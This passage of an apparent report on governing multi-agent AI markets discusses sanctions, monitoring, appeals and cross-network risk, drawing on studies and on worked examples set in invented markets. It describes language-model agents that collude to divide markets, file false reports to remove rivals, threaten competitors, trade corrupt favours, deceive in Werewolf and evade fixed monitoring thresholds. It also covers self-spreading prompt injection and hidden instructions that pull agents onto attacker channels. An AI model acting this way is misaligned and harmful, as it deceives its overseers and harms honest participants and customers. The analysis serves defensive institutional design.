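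The written ban made little difference on average, but its effect varied between models. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. The ban explicitly named market division, so it probably didn't fail because of vague wording. It also included an instruction to firms to maximise their own profits, which may have weakened it.

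The whole package reduced market division, but the results don't show how much of the effect came from the fines. Firms in the enforced condition also received notices with the instruction to "diversify across commodities" and an update on their progress each round, whereas the written ban stayed the same. A fairer test of sanctions would add a condition with the same notices but no fines.

Another weakness is that the collusion score measures the same two things the Oracle penalises, dominance and specialisation. The agents clearly learned to avoid what triggered the fines, but customers may not have been better off. For example, two firms could share both products equally while each produced too little. The Oracle might detect this because it also checks for unusually similar outputs, but the score would not show it. The main results don't include prices, and the fall in profits doesn't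 show whether customers benefited, because it reflects the fines as well as any increase in competition.

The threat of sanctions also didn't prevent most breaches. The institution acted in 81 of the 90 enforced runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The Controller blocked another 244 suspension requests because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. No run in any condition scored 0. The graph seems to have worked mainly by correcting firms after they had started to divide the market.

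Enforcement was also much easier than it would be on Millgate. The Oracle saw every quantity, there were only two firms, and neither could return under a new name. No firm was known to be competing honestly, so the experiment can't show how often the Oracle would fine an innocent one. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and they want to test larger markets and firms that can communicate. The models were small, fast versions from 2025. More capable ones might respond better to the incentives or find better ways around them.

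### Graduated sanctions

The governance graph uses rising penalties, a pattern Ostrom found in human communities. A mild first penalty makes sense when the offence may be a mistake or the accusation may be wrong. It also gives the principal a chance to fix the agent before the damage grows.

However, if graduated sanctions start with only a warning, an agent can break a rule once without being fined. That is harmless if the warning makes the next penalty more likely or more severe, because the agent then has something to lose. But an agent that can change its identity after every warning is never fined. Graduated sanctions therefore depend even more than ordinary fines on stable identities. They also suit query limits better than food safety, where the first breach may do irreversible harm.

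Johnson's Deliberative Curation protocol adapts graduated sanctions to AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Agents propose entries, review them and vote on disputed ones. A misbehaving agent first receives a warning, then a lower rate limit, then a suspension of privileges and eventually a ban. Violations such as coordinated manipulation count more than poor contributions. Agents and their operators can look up their standing at any time, so Johnson doesn't accept ignorance of it as an excuse.

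The protocol also tries to distinguish broken agents from hostile ones. It treats random errors, such as badly formatted or duplicate submissions, as signs of a malfunction, and errors that consistently favour poor content as signs of manipulation. A malfunctioning agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. This doesn't count as an offence, and the operator can repair the agent and restore it. But the ordinary sanctions apply if quarantine runs past a time limit. The limit is useful because a hostile agent could otherwise add random errors to get the milder treatment.

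Johnson tested parts of the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents of seven behavioural types. The protocol chose entries with somewhat higher precision than a simple majority vote (82.6% versus 79.1% under moderate adversity, and 80.7% versus 74.0% under greater stress). But the simulation never used the graduated sanctions, so it didn't test whether they work. The Cournot experiment did use escalating penalties, but didn't compare them with a fixed fine. Whether escalating penalties work better on AI agents than fixed ones is still an open question.

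### Joint logs, market-wide monitoring and automatic pauses

All these sanctions need evidence. Suppose the Lantern's records show an order for 18 crates and Okafor's show one for 80. Each company controls its own log and will probably insist that its agent was right. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. They recommend a shared identity system, a joint log in which members can detect changes, and each member's signature on the records of its own agents' actions.

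On Millgate, both agents could sign the same copy of each order before it took effect. Each log entry could include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that changes to old entries could be detected. The signatures would show what each party had committed to, but not that its statements were true. Agents shouldn't be able to edit the logs of their own actions. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents falsified such records.

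A joint log is also necessary for detecting harm that can't be seen in any single transaction. Reid and colleagues want operators to check the whole population of agents for synchronised price changes, bids that reinforce each other and closely correlated changes in supply. They would also have the joining agreement require members to monitor their own agents' messages and written reasoning and share the results, because sellers benefit from collusion.

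Monitoring must distinguish collusion from similar responses to the same events. A frost may raise every wholesaler's tomato prices on the same morning, and agents running on the same model may react in nearly the same way. Suppose 5 in 100 groups of sellers collude, and a monitoring program flags 80% of the colluding groups and 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 4 colluding groups and about 9.5 honest ones. Roughly 70% of its alarms will be false, so an alarm justifies an investigation but not a fine.

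Investigators can test the agents directly by replaying past interactions under different conditions, as Idowu and colleagues suggest. Millgate, for example, might rerun a pricing decision with the rival's prices hidden. If an agent still raises its price because its costs have risen, the frost is a plausible explanation. If it cuts the price, it was probably responding to its rival. Idowu and colleagues also recommend random audits, since agents could otherwise behave well only when they expect to be checked.

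Some problems develop too quickly to investigate first. Automatic pauses, or circuit breakers, respond to the state of the whole market without identifying a culprit first. Reid and colleagues propose responding in stages, from lower rate limits to a pause of the whole system. If total queries suddenly tripled, for example, Millgate could slow every agent's queries and stop trading only if that failed. For slower markets, Reid and colleagues also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect, to give people and other agents time to respond.

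A pause also stops honest members from trading, so a false alarm can be expensive. Operators have to decide whether to publish what triggers a pause. Reid and colleagues would keep secret the triggers that protect shared resources, so that agents can't stay just below them. *Institutional AI* publishes its whole enforcement program so that members can check it. Millgate could publish the rules and penalties but show the exact alarm thresholds only to an independent auditor. This would be less transparent, but it would make evasion harder, and members would not have to rely on the operator's word alone.

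### When no single agent caused the harm

Sometimes investigators can't identify a culprit even with a complete log. If ten agents each stay within their query limits but happen to send all their queries in the same minute, the service may slow down even though nobody broke a rule. In tacit price-fixing, each agent responds to the others, and the high price results from their combined behavior. Idowu and colleagues describe attribution as a central difficulty for sanctions, because a penalty may be arbitrary if nobody can connect the harm to a particular agent.

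Penalising the whole group can help preserve good behaviour but may not restore it once it has broken down. Suppose Millgate fines all ten restaurants whenever the lookup service slows down. If the other nine comply, the Lantern's choice decides whether the service slows, and a fine above 2 is enough to deter it from flooding the service. If the other nine already flood the service, the Lantern will be fined whatever its agent does. In the deterrence condition, *p* and *q* are then both 1, so *p* − *q* is 0 and no fine gives the Lantern a reason to stop.

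It is usually better to turn the shared goal into duties that each agent can meet on its own. For example, Millgate can assign time slots for large batches of queries and penalise agents that ignore theirs. If it can't define individual duties in advance, it can pause the market and then change the rules without punishing anyone.

Rewarding participants for disclosure is another way to identify who is responsible. Competition authorities often give immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. In the European truck cartel, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose similar leniency for agents that hand over evidence of collusion. This could expose an explicit agreement, but an agent that has learned to match its rivals' prices may not recognise this as collusion, and so may not report it. A network would also need protection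 against false reports.

### More than punishment

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that more punishment is not enough for societies of agents, because enforcement can take a lot of resources, punishments can provoke further punishments, and relations may not recover afterwards. It recommends studying what makes sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, and varying the paths to repair as well as the penalties.

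The governance graph meets part of this demand. Its notices explain a firm's standing, its penalties increase gradually, and firms can recover. But the firms had no say in the rules and no way to appeal. Its fines could also discourage useful behaviour. A firm that specialises heavily in a product because it can make it more cheaply may look like a cartel member, and the instruction to diversify could move production to a less efficient rival.

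Punishment is also the wrong remedy when agents fail for other reasons. The buyer and supplier who read 03-07-2026 differently need a shared date format, because a fine would not tell either which date was correct. The GovSim fishing groups overfished more when they lost their monthly discussion, even though it carried no penalties. Törnberg also argues for reciprocal duties. In his example of a scientific journal for AI agents, operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. He warns that credits could encourage superficial reviews, so the reviews need checking too.

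Legitimacy is harder to build into software than a fine or a credit. Törnberg wants institutions to record the reasons for their decisions and allow independent appeals, because an appeal to the same biased decision-maker achieves little. But a market with thousands of agents could produce far more disputes than people can review. The Cournot institution issued nearly five fines per run with only two firms. Millgate could let software handle small, easily refunded penalties and require a person to approve any long suspension or removal. In an emergency, it could suspend an agent immediately, as long as a person reviewed the decision soon afterwards.

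## Can enforcement be turned against agents that keep the rules?

An agent can use a network's enforcement system to remove a rival that has kept the rules. On Millgate, another wholesaler's agent could falsely report Okafor's agent for mislabelling lettuce, and take over its customers if Millgate removed it. The operator can also abuse enforcement, because it decides which reports to believe and often writes the rules.

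### False reports in three simulated environments

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied false reporting among competing language-model agents. They built three environments, each with written rules adapted from a real policy.

| Environment | What each agent does | What it tries to win | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Advertises an assigned product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising standards |
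| Chatbot | Answers the same request as a randomly chosen opponent | A majority of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Chooses a catch from a shared lake, as in GovSim | Fish | A United Nations code for fisheries |

The social media and chatbot environments had 16 to 64 agents, and the fishing environment had 4 to 20. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds. In any round, an agent could report others and give its reasons. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

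Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on harmful advice and insecure code. This material had nothing to do with advertising, chatbots or fishing, and the agents still had instructions to follow the rules. The good agents in these runs had similar training on sound advice and secure code.

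Other bad agents were given a hostile prompt but no special training. The mildest prompt told them to win at all costs and didn't mention reports. A stronger one hinted that they could get rivals removed, and the most explicit told them to invent reasons for reporting rivals.

In the first experiment, any report immediately removed the reported agent. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good ones. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse reports, but some stated their motive in their written reasoning. One decided to report another agent because that agent's advertisement for a speaker might draw customers away. A few threatened competitors or asked other agents to report someone. The main pattern was the same with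 a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

### Why the fishing agents reported accurately

In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A fisher gains most from removing an agent that overfishes, because overfishing leaves less for everyone and can destroy the stock. An advertiser, by contrast, gains when any rival disappears, whether or not the rival is honest.

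That is plausible, but removing a careful fisher also leaves more fish for the others, so false reports should still have brought some benefit. Accurate reports were also easier for the fishers to make because they could all see everyone's catch, whereas advertisers saw only the most popular posts and chatbots saw only their last opponent's answer. Hiding the catches would help show how much of the accuracy came from better information.

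The agents with hostile prompts were less selective. Even those told only to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The simplest, called Naive, is the one from the first experiment. Under it, one false report is enough to remove an honest agent.

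The second mechanism, Checked, uses a very small language model to verify each report. The verifier reads the rules, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's visible actions over the last three rounds. The system removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. But this adds a check for every report, and a false reporter loses nothing by trying again. If the verifier wrongly confirms 5% of false reports and its errors are independent, a rival that falsely reports Okafor's agent in all 15 rounds has a 54% chance of getting it removed (1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54).

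Backfire removes the reporter whenever the verifier rejects a report, which makes repeated attempts dangerous. However, it punishes one honest mistake as severely as a long series of lies. It also removes an agent when the verifier wrongly rejects its report.

RepVote uses the reporter's record instead of a single report. Each agent has a reputation

ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *f*)

where *v* is the number of its reports that the verifier has confirmed and *f* the number it has rejected. The constants α = 2 and β = 1 give a newcomer a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the verifier examines the case only when that score reaches 2/3. Afterwards the suspicion score returns to zero and the reputations of everyone who reported the agent change accordingly. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, and one mistake lowers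 its reputation to 1/2 instead of getting it removed.

RepVote's weakness is that an agent can pay for lies with accurate reports, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. Two valid reports for every false one keep the reputation at exactly 2/3, however long the agent continues. EscRepVote makes each false report more expensive than the last:

ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *k* × *f*(*f* + 1)/2)

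With *k* = 3, the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

| Agent's record | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| 9 valid, 1 false | 11/13 ≈ 0.85 | 11/15 ≈ 0.73 |
| 10 valid, 10 false | 12/23 ≈ 0.52 | 12/178 ≈ 0.07 |

The mostly accurate agent can still trigger a check alone under either formula. For the agent with ten false reports, two new reports are enough under RepVote, but EscRepVote requires ten. An attacker that files 300 reports and keeps its reputation at or above 2/3 can include 100 false ones under RepVote but only 9 under EscRepVote.

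Under the same formula, honest agents lose much of their reputation over time. If an honest agent's reports are wrong 5% of the time, its reputation is about 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.54 after 200, and keeps falling towards zero. This hardly matters in 15 rounds, but it would on a market that runs for years. Millgate could let old mistakes expire, although a patient attacker would benefit too. An agent with a reputation of 0.07 can also get back to 0.67 by registering under a new name, so EscRepVote needs the same protection against Sybil attacks as any other sanction.

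### Which mechanism worked best

To score a mechanism, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of rule-breakers it had removed against the share of compliant agents it had removed as the run went on. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would produce. A score of 1 is therefore no better than chance. These are averages over eight runs, with the best score in each row in bold:

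| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hinted abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media, explicit abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
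| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hinted abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, explicit abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, hinted abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, explicit abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

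EscRepVote came first in four settings and second in seven. Backfire came first in five, all against agents whose prompts hinted at abuse or demanded it. It quickly removed those agents because they lied so often. But against fine-tuned chatbot agents it scored 0.72, worse than chance, because it also removed compliant agents for honest mistakes and for the verifier's errors.

EscRepVote responds to a false report by reducing the weight of that agent's later reports, never by removing the agent. This makes it slower against constant liars but much safer for honest reporters. It did clearly worse than RepVote in the fishing environment with fine-tuned agents, perhaps because the bad agents' reports there were mostly accurate and a harsh penalty suppressed useful information. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to an operator who doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect, which seems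 right given how badly Backfire can fail.

Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with four runs per setting instead of eight, it scored 3.40 against fine-tuned social media agents, compared with 2.76 in the table.

Every agent in the simulation was either good or bad throughout, whereas real agents may behave well for months and then change. Half of the agents were bad, which is probably a larger share than a market with admission tests would face. The only penalty was permanent removal, so the results don't show whether a lower limit or a short suspension would do less harm to honest agents. The bad agents didn't attack the verifier, for example by putting a prompt injection in the reason for a report.

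An AI judge, GPT-5 mini, decided which agents had broken a rule. A stronger model agreed with it on 81% to 89% of agents, but GPT-5 mini missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the stronger model found. Some of the reports counted as false were therefore probably accurate.

### When the enforcer is biased

All the mechanisms except Naive depend on an honest verifier. Suppose Millgate starts to sell its own vegetables, and its verifier wrongly confirms 2% of false reports against Millgate's agents but 10% of those against other sellers. Okafor is then five times as likely as one of Millgate's agents to lose its place over a false report. Reputation scores would make this worse, since agents that falsely accuse Okafor would earn credit each time the verifier confirmed their report.

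An unbiased verifier can still enforce a rule meant to exclude rivals. If Millgate required every wholesaler to buy a safety certificate for 5,000 a year, the certificate would cost 0.05 a crate for a company that sells 100,000 crates a year and 5 a crate for one that sells 1,000. The large company might support the rule for that reason alone. Such a rule can also be a sensible precaution, so the test should be whether a cheaper rule would keep food just as safe.

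Members can misuse their power over one another too. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, where agents governed their own fishery, some groups sacrificed members when the lake couldn't feed everyone. Their willingness to do so depended on scarcity and on one sentence framing the situation, and agents were much less willing to exile others when the group started with reserves. On Millgate, a vote to remove a member might depend more on how the operator words the question than on anything the member did.

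Replacing human officials with AI agents wouldn't remove the risk of corruption. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) put language-model agents in government roles, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three invented structures. Another model judged whether each run included a clear breach or abuse of authority. It found one in 30% of GPT-5 mini's runs when authority was distributed and oversight was collective, compared with 75% and 87.5% under the other two structures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 10%, compared with 40% and 80%.

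Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except where a model is capable enough to overwhelm any structure. That exception doesn't fit their results well. The two models that failed in every run, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, are both small, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest failure rate under two of the three structures. Judging by the percentages, most combinations also seem to have had only about ten runs. A safer conclusion is that both the model and the structure matter. Light safeguards helped in some settings but didn't reliably prevent severe abuse.

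An official's incentives can also change its behaviour. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), five of six models traded private favours when they were paid to act as managers. Claude did so even without pay, and GPT-4o never did. Some of the deals seemed to help enforce the rules, so an outsider would have struggled to tell governance from corruption. A test of an unpaid AI verifier may therefore give little reassurance about one whose rewards depend on the operator's sales.

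### Cooperation through manipulation

Enforcers can also frighten or mislead agents into cooperating. For example, Millgate might reduce queries to its lookup service by sending false warnings that it is about to remove members. Compliance would improve, but the operator would have deceived agents that had done nothing wrong.

In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), de Curtò and de Zarzà simulated this problem in a network of 80 agents, where a few had many connections and most had few. Every ten steps, a language model proposed a message policy to encourage cooperation. The software added variations of it, along with planted manipulative policies, and then chose one from the six candidates. The experiment compared three ways of choosing:

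- The unconstrained version chose whatever should produce the most cooperation.
- The filter rejected fear, exaggeration, misleading claims and very intense messages, and then chose the most intense policy left.
- Full governance used the same filter but also counted manipulation and pressure against the remaining candidates. It weakened the chosen message by 30% and made its effects fade faster.

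De Curtò and de Zarzà measured the outcome with an Ethical Cooperation Score, *C* × *A* × *I* × *F*. *C* is the rate of cooperation, *A* is autonomy (how little the messages push agents' choices), *I* is the integrity of the information, and *F* is fairness between well-connected and poorly connected agents. Because the values are multiplied, a low value for any one of them lowers the whole score.

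| Measure | Unconstrained | Filter only | Full governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Ethical Cooperation Score | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

Full governance lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points but improved the other three measures. The unconstrained version chose a fear-based policy all ten times and aimed it at the best-connected agents. But the fear-based policies had been planted, and the language model's own proposals were factual appeals to morality. So the result shows that choosing messages only for their effect on cooperation favours manipulation when it is available, but not that a language model will suggest it.

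The simulation also built in the trade-off between cooperation and autonomy. Its agents were formulas, not language models. More exposure to messages raised an agent's chance of cooperating by definition, and it lowered the autonomy measure. The researchers didn't run a version without messages, which would have shown whether the agents needed any persuasion. They also claim that the filter alone was insufficient, but it scored close to full governance, and the difference wasn't statistically significant over five runs (*p* = 0.22).

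A follow-up, *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, used 30 agents whose language models could react to each message. Manipulation did not increase cooperation, which averaged 26% over five runs with unconstrained messages and 28% with full governance. The backlash rates were 61% and 31%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The agents may have reacted partly to labels, since the software marked governed messages as approved by the community and manipulative ones as urgent warnings.

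The follow-up again found no significant difference between full governance and the filter. Both scored far above the unconstrained version, mainly because any misleading message reduced the integrity value, and therefore the whole score, to zero. Without integrity in the score, the advantage disappeared. Someone who cares about honesty has good reason to include integrity, but the score can't prove that honesty matters. For Millgate, a simple ban on false or threatening enforcement notices would probably achieve most of the benefit.

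### Appeals

An appeal gives an agent's principal a chance to get a wrong decision corrected. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes testing whether the person affected can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy. It recommends that a company keep its appeals unit separate from the original decision-makers, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator for cases the unit can't settle. If Millgate removed Okafor's agent, it would have to tell Okafor which rule the agent had allegedly broken and show him the evidence, and someone who had no part in the removal would review the decision.

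Few systems seem to offer anything like this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of published agent systems and designs, found only two that clearly described how to recover from or reverse an action. Only one, a general design proposal rather than a working agent, clearly let people contest a decision. The gap is worst for people who never chose to use the agent. A diner made ill by a mislabelled ingredient, for example, may not know which agent bought it or where to complain.

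Appeals can also be too slow. Okafor's lettuce could rot during one that takes three days. Reid and colleagues recommend that agreements name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and allow time to cancel high-value commitments, but they note that this works only at human speed. Blycha and colleagues propose that counterparties restrict an agent only after someone has verified the breach, keep the restriction proportionate, and restore the agent's standing once its principal has put things right. This suits most commercial disputes, but Millgate has to suspend sales at once when food may be poisonous. If the accusation proves false, it should compensate Okafor.

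A second review helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If two independent verifiers each wrongly condemn 5% of honest agents, about 0.25% of honest agents will be condemned by both. If the second verifier is the same model reading the same evidence, the figure may stay close to 5%. Appeals that overturn wrongful penalties more often than deserved ones can restore some of the deterrence that false accusations take away.

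Bad agents could misuse appeals as they misused reports, for instance by appealing every decision so that they can keep trading. Millgate could charge a small fee and refund it when an appeal succeeds, or give lower priority to principals whose appeals repeatedly fail. None of Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms included an appeal, so there is no measurement of how many wrongly removed agents appeals would have restored.

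### Separation of roles and outside audit

An operator that writes the rules, enforces them and hears appeals judges its own conduct. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that separate bodies make the rules, carry out the work and judge the results. On Millgate, a council of restaurants and wholesalers could approve the rules, the operator could run the market, and an outside panel could hear appeals. Ruan illustrates the proposal with a design for cross-border payments but doesn't test it. Ruan also works for the foundation that promotes the system.

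The closest evidence for separation is Vedanta and Kumaraguru's finding that a structure with distributed authority had the lowest failure rate for three of the six models. But the structures they compared also differed in other ways, including how they coordinated the economy, so separation alone may not explain the benefit. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a working, transparent and adaptable legal system gave vulnerable agents better protection in a simulated labour dispute. Its framework can also simulate corruption by randomly changing judgments. Both studies suggest that institutional design matters, but neither tested an agent marketplace.

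Outside auditors could look for bias by planting reports whose correct answers they already know. They might submit 200 false reports against test agents that appear to belong to Millgate and 200 against test agents that appear to belong to other sellers. With the biased verifier described earlier, they would expect about 4 wrongful confirmations in the first group and 20 in the second, a difference too large to blame on chance. They should also include accurate reports, because a biased operator may protect its own agents by ignoring real violations.

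The auditors would need access to the full record of decisions, including the cases the operator dismissed. De Curtò and de Zarzà's system kept such a record for its messages, listing 23 rejected policies out of 60 with the reasons for each. Members should jointly choose and pay the auditors, because an auditor that depends on the operator for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

An audit of this kind would expose a biased verifier, but it would not flag the 5,000 certificate, because Millgate would require one from every wholesaler. Small wholesalers would need votes on the council that approves the rules, or protection under competition law, to challenge that requirement.

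## What happens when networks with different rules connect?

A member council and outside auditors can keep Millgate's rules fair, but they have no authority beyond Millgate. Suppose the Lantern and Okafor Produce also trade on Quayside, a second invented market with its own operator and rules. Their agents are then subject to both sets of rules, which can differ in four ways.

| Case | Example | Can one agent satisfy both sides? |
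|---|---|---|
| The same words have different meanings | Both markets require a delivery date, but one puts the day first and the other the month | Yes, once somebody notices |
| The rules contradict each other | Millgate requires sellers to publish prices at once, and Quayside forbids it | Not in the same sale |
| Strict rules meet lax ones | Millgate demands evidence for allergen declarations, and Quayside takes the seller's word | Yes, by following the stricter rule |
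| Rules meet none | A Millgate member buys saffron from an unknown agent on the open web | Only one side has rules to satisfy |

### Four kinds of mismatch

In the coffee order that Reid and colleagues describe, both agents handled the form correctly but read the quantity and the date, 03-07-2026, differently. Software that checks the format of messages would have passed the order, because both entries were valid. Reid and colleagues call this a silent failure. They add that words such as "deadline" and "authorised" can also differ in meaning between organisations, and that a hostile agent could exploit the difference. The two markets can address this with little effort by agreeing on a shared vocabulary and having each agent restate the terms in full before committing. Restating the order as "eighteen crates on Friday 3 July 2026" would have exposed the mistake.

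Restating the terms doesn't help when the rules contradict each other. Millgate might want every price published within an hour so that restaurants can compare sellers. Quayside might keep prices secret for a week so that sellers can't match each other's. Both policies are reasonable, but if Okafor's agent sells lettuce from Millgate to a buyer on Quayside, it has to break one rule or refuse the sale. An agent without instructions for this situation will make the choice itself, and its principal may not find out until an operator imposes a fine.

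When one market's rules are merely stricter than another's, an agent can always comply with both, so it is easy to overlook the problem the difference creates. Suppose a wholesaler buys spice mix on Quayside, where nobody has checked it for mustard, and resells it on Millgate with the original declaration. Every agent on Millgate may have followed Millgate's rules as far as it could tell, but the diners' safety now depends on Quayside's checks.

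Even a lax market has an operator who can answer questions, suspend a seller or be persuaded to adopt better rules, but the unknown saffron seller has no operator. Even honest agents do badly without common rules of procedure. In the scheduling experiments by Chugh and colleagues, two agents running on GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of 162 messages to arrange one meeting, largely because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after booking it. One agent that kept making excuses could also hold up a whole group. Nobody had specified how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting, and the group booked it in at most 60% of runs.

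With no shared rules, an agent also can't easily tell whether another agent is confused or hostile. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which a player conceals that it is working against the rest. The deceiving agents won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly even when competent humans play.

### How harm crosses from one network to the other

The Lantern's agent is a bridge agent if it trades on both markets. It can pick up a false claim, a faulty file or a hostile instruction on Quayside and bring it to Millgate, where other agents trust the agent because it has a valid credential. The credential correctly shows that the agent belongs to the Lantern, but it doesn't cover what the agent picked up on Quayside.

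A bridge agent can do damage even if no one has compromised it. Chugh and colleagues tested a case in which a student wanted to meet someone who would have declined his invitation. His agent asked a mutual acquaintance's agent to host a gathering, invite the target and keep his involvement quiet. The plan produced an invitation in 10% of runs with one set of models and 20% with the other. His involvement stayed hidden in only 10% and 0% of runs, respectively. In another test, an adversary had several students' agents each ask for a professor's availability on a single weekday, then combined the answers into a full weekly calendar. A rule against revealing the whole calendar would not have caught any of the individual requests. Wholesalers forbidden to exchange price lists on Millgate could do much the same by having agents on Quayside ask for one price each.

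Two networks can also affect each other through a shared tool, even if no agent belongs to both. Suppose agents on both markets use the same online translation service. An attacker who takes over the service may return correct translations with added text meant to redirect the agents that read them. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports that an attack on the public library of add-on skills for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, involved 1,184 malicious skills. Human review of such tools may become rarer if AI writes more of them. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which the share of AI agent tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

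An agent that follows an outside link leaves its network. A counterparty might send a web address and propose continuing the negotiation there, or suggest a different messaging service. If the agent agrees, Millgate's limits, logs and monitors no longer apply to the conversation. The security company Zenity Labs has demonstrated a version of this, in which hidden instructions led an agent to open a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents treat any address from a counterparty as information only, and not visit it unless it is on an approved list.

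The most worrying threat to cross these links is a prompt injection that spreads itself. It gets the agent it hijacks to pass the text on in a message, summary or shared file, so each agent that reads it may spread it further. Lee and Tiwari named this "prompt infection" in 2024. A compromised agent may reword the text before sending it, so a filter that looks for known wording may miss it. Each company involved sees only something slightly odd, such as one unexpected message, and may have no dealings with the company where the infection started.

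### Two outbreaks that would die out separately

Suppose such an instruction spreads in rounds. On Millgate, which filters its messages well, each newly compromised agent compromises an average of 0.5 others in the next round. On Quayside, the average is 0.9. If the markets are separate, both outbreaks die out because each round is smaller than the one before. Ten compromised agents on Quayside would lead to about 100 in total (10 ÷ (1 − 0.9)), including the original ten.

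Now connect the markets, and suppose each compromised agent also compromises 0.3 agents in the other market. If *m* is the number of newly compromised agents on Millgate and *q* the number on Quayside, the next round has

- 0.5*m* + 0.3*q* on Millgate
- 0.3*m* + 0.9*q* on Quayside

| Round | Quayside alone | Millgate, connected | Quayside, connected | Connected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
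| 1 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 21.5 |

The mix between the two markets soon settles down, and every round is then about 6% larger than the last. This joint growth factor, *g*, is the larger solution of

(*g* − 0.5)(*g* − 0.9) = 0.3 × 0.3

which is 0.7 + √0.13 ≈ 1.06. The outbreak now keeps growing until it runs out of agents to compromise or somebody intervenes. Neither operator would have predicted this from tests of its own market.

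The result assumes that agents keep all their old contacts when they gain new ones across the link. If they instead replace some old contacts with new ones, the total stays at 0.5 for a compromised agent on Millgate (0.2 at home and 0.3 across) and 0.9 for one on Quayside (0.6 and 0.3). The joint growth factor is then only 0.76, and the outbreak dies out. So a connection that brings agents new business is riskier than one that redirects existing business. The swap is harmless only if the new contacts are no easier to compromise than the old ones.

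The markets can also use the equation to decide where to intervene. The connected outbreak dies out if Quayside lowers its figure from 0.9 to just under 0.82. Millgate would have to lower its figure from 0.5 to under 0.1 for the same result, so it might be cheaper for Millgate to pay for better filters on Quayside than to improve its own. Alternatively, the markets could weaken the link between them from 0.3 to 0.22 in both directions, which is just enough and means stopping about a quarter of the compromises that would otherwise cross.

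If compromise can spread only from Quayside to Millgate, the link can't produce a growing outbreak, because nothing spreads back to Quayside. But it can still harm Millgate. The 100 compromised agents on Quayside would compromise about 30 on Millgate, and further spread from those 30 would bring the total there to about 60.

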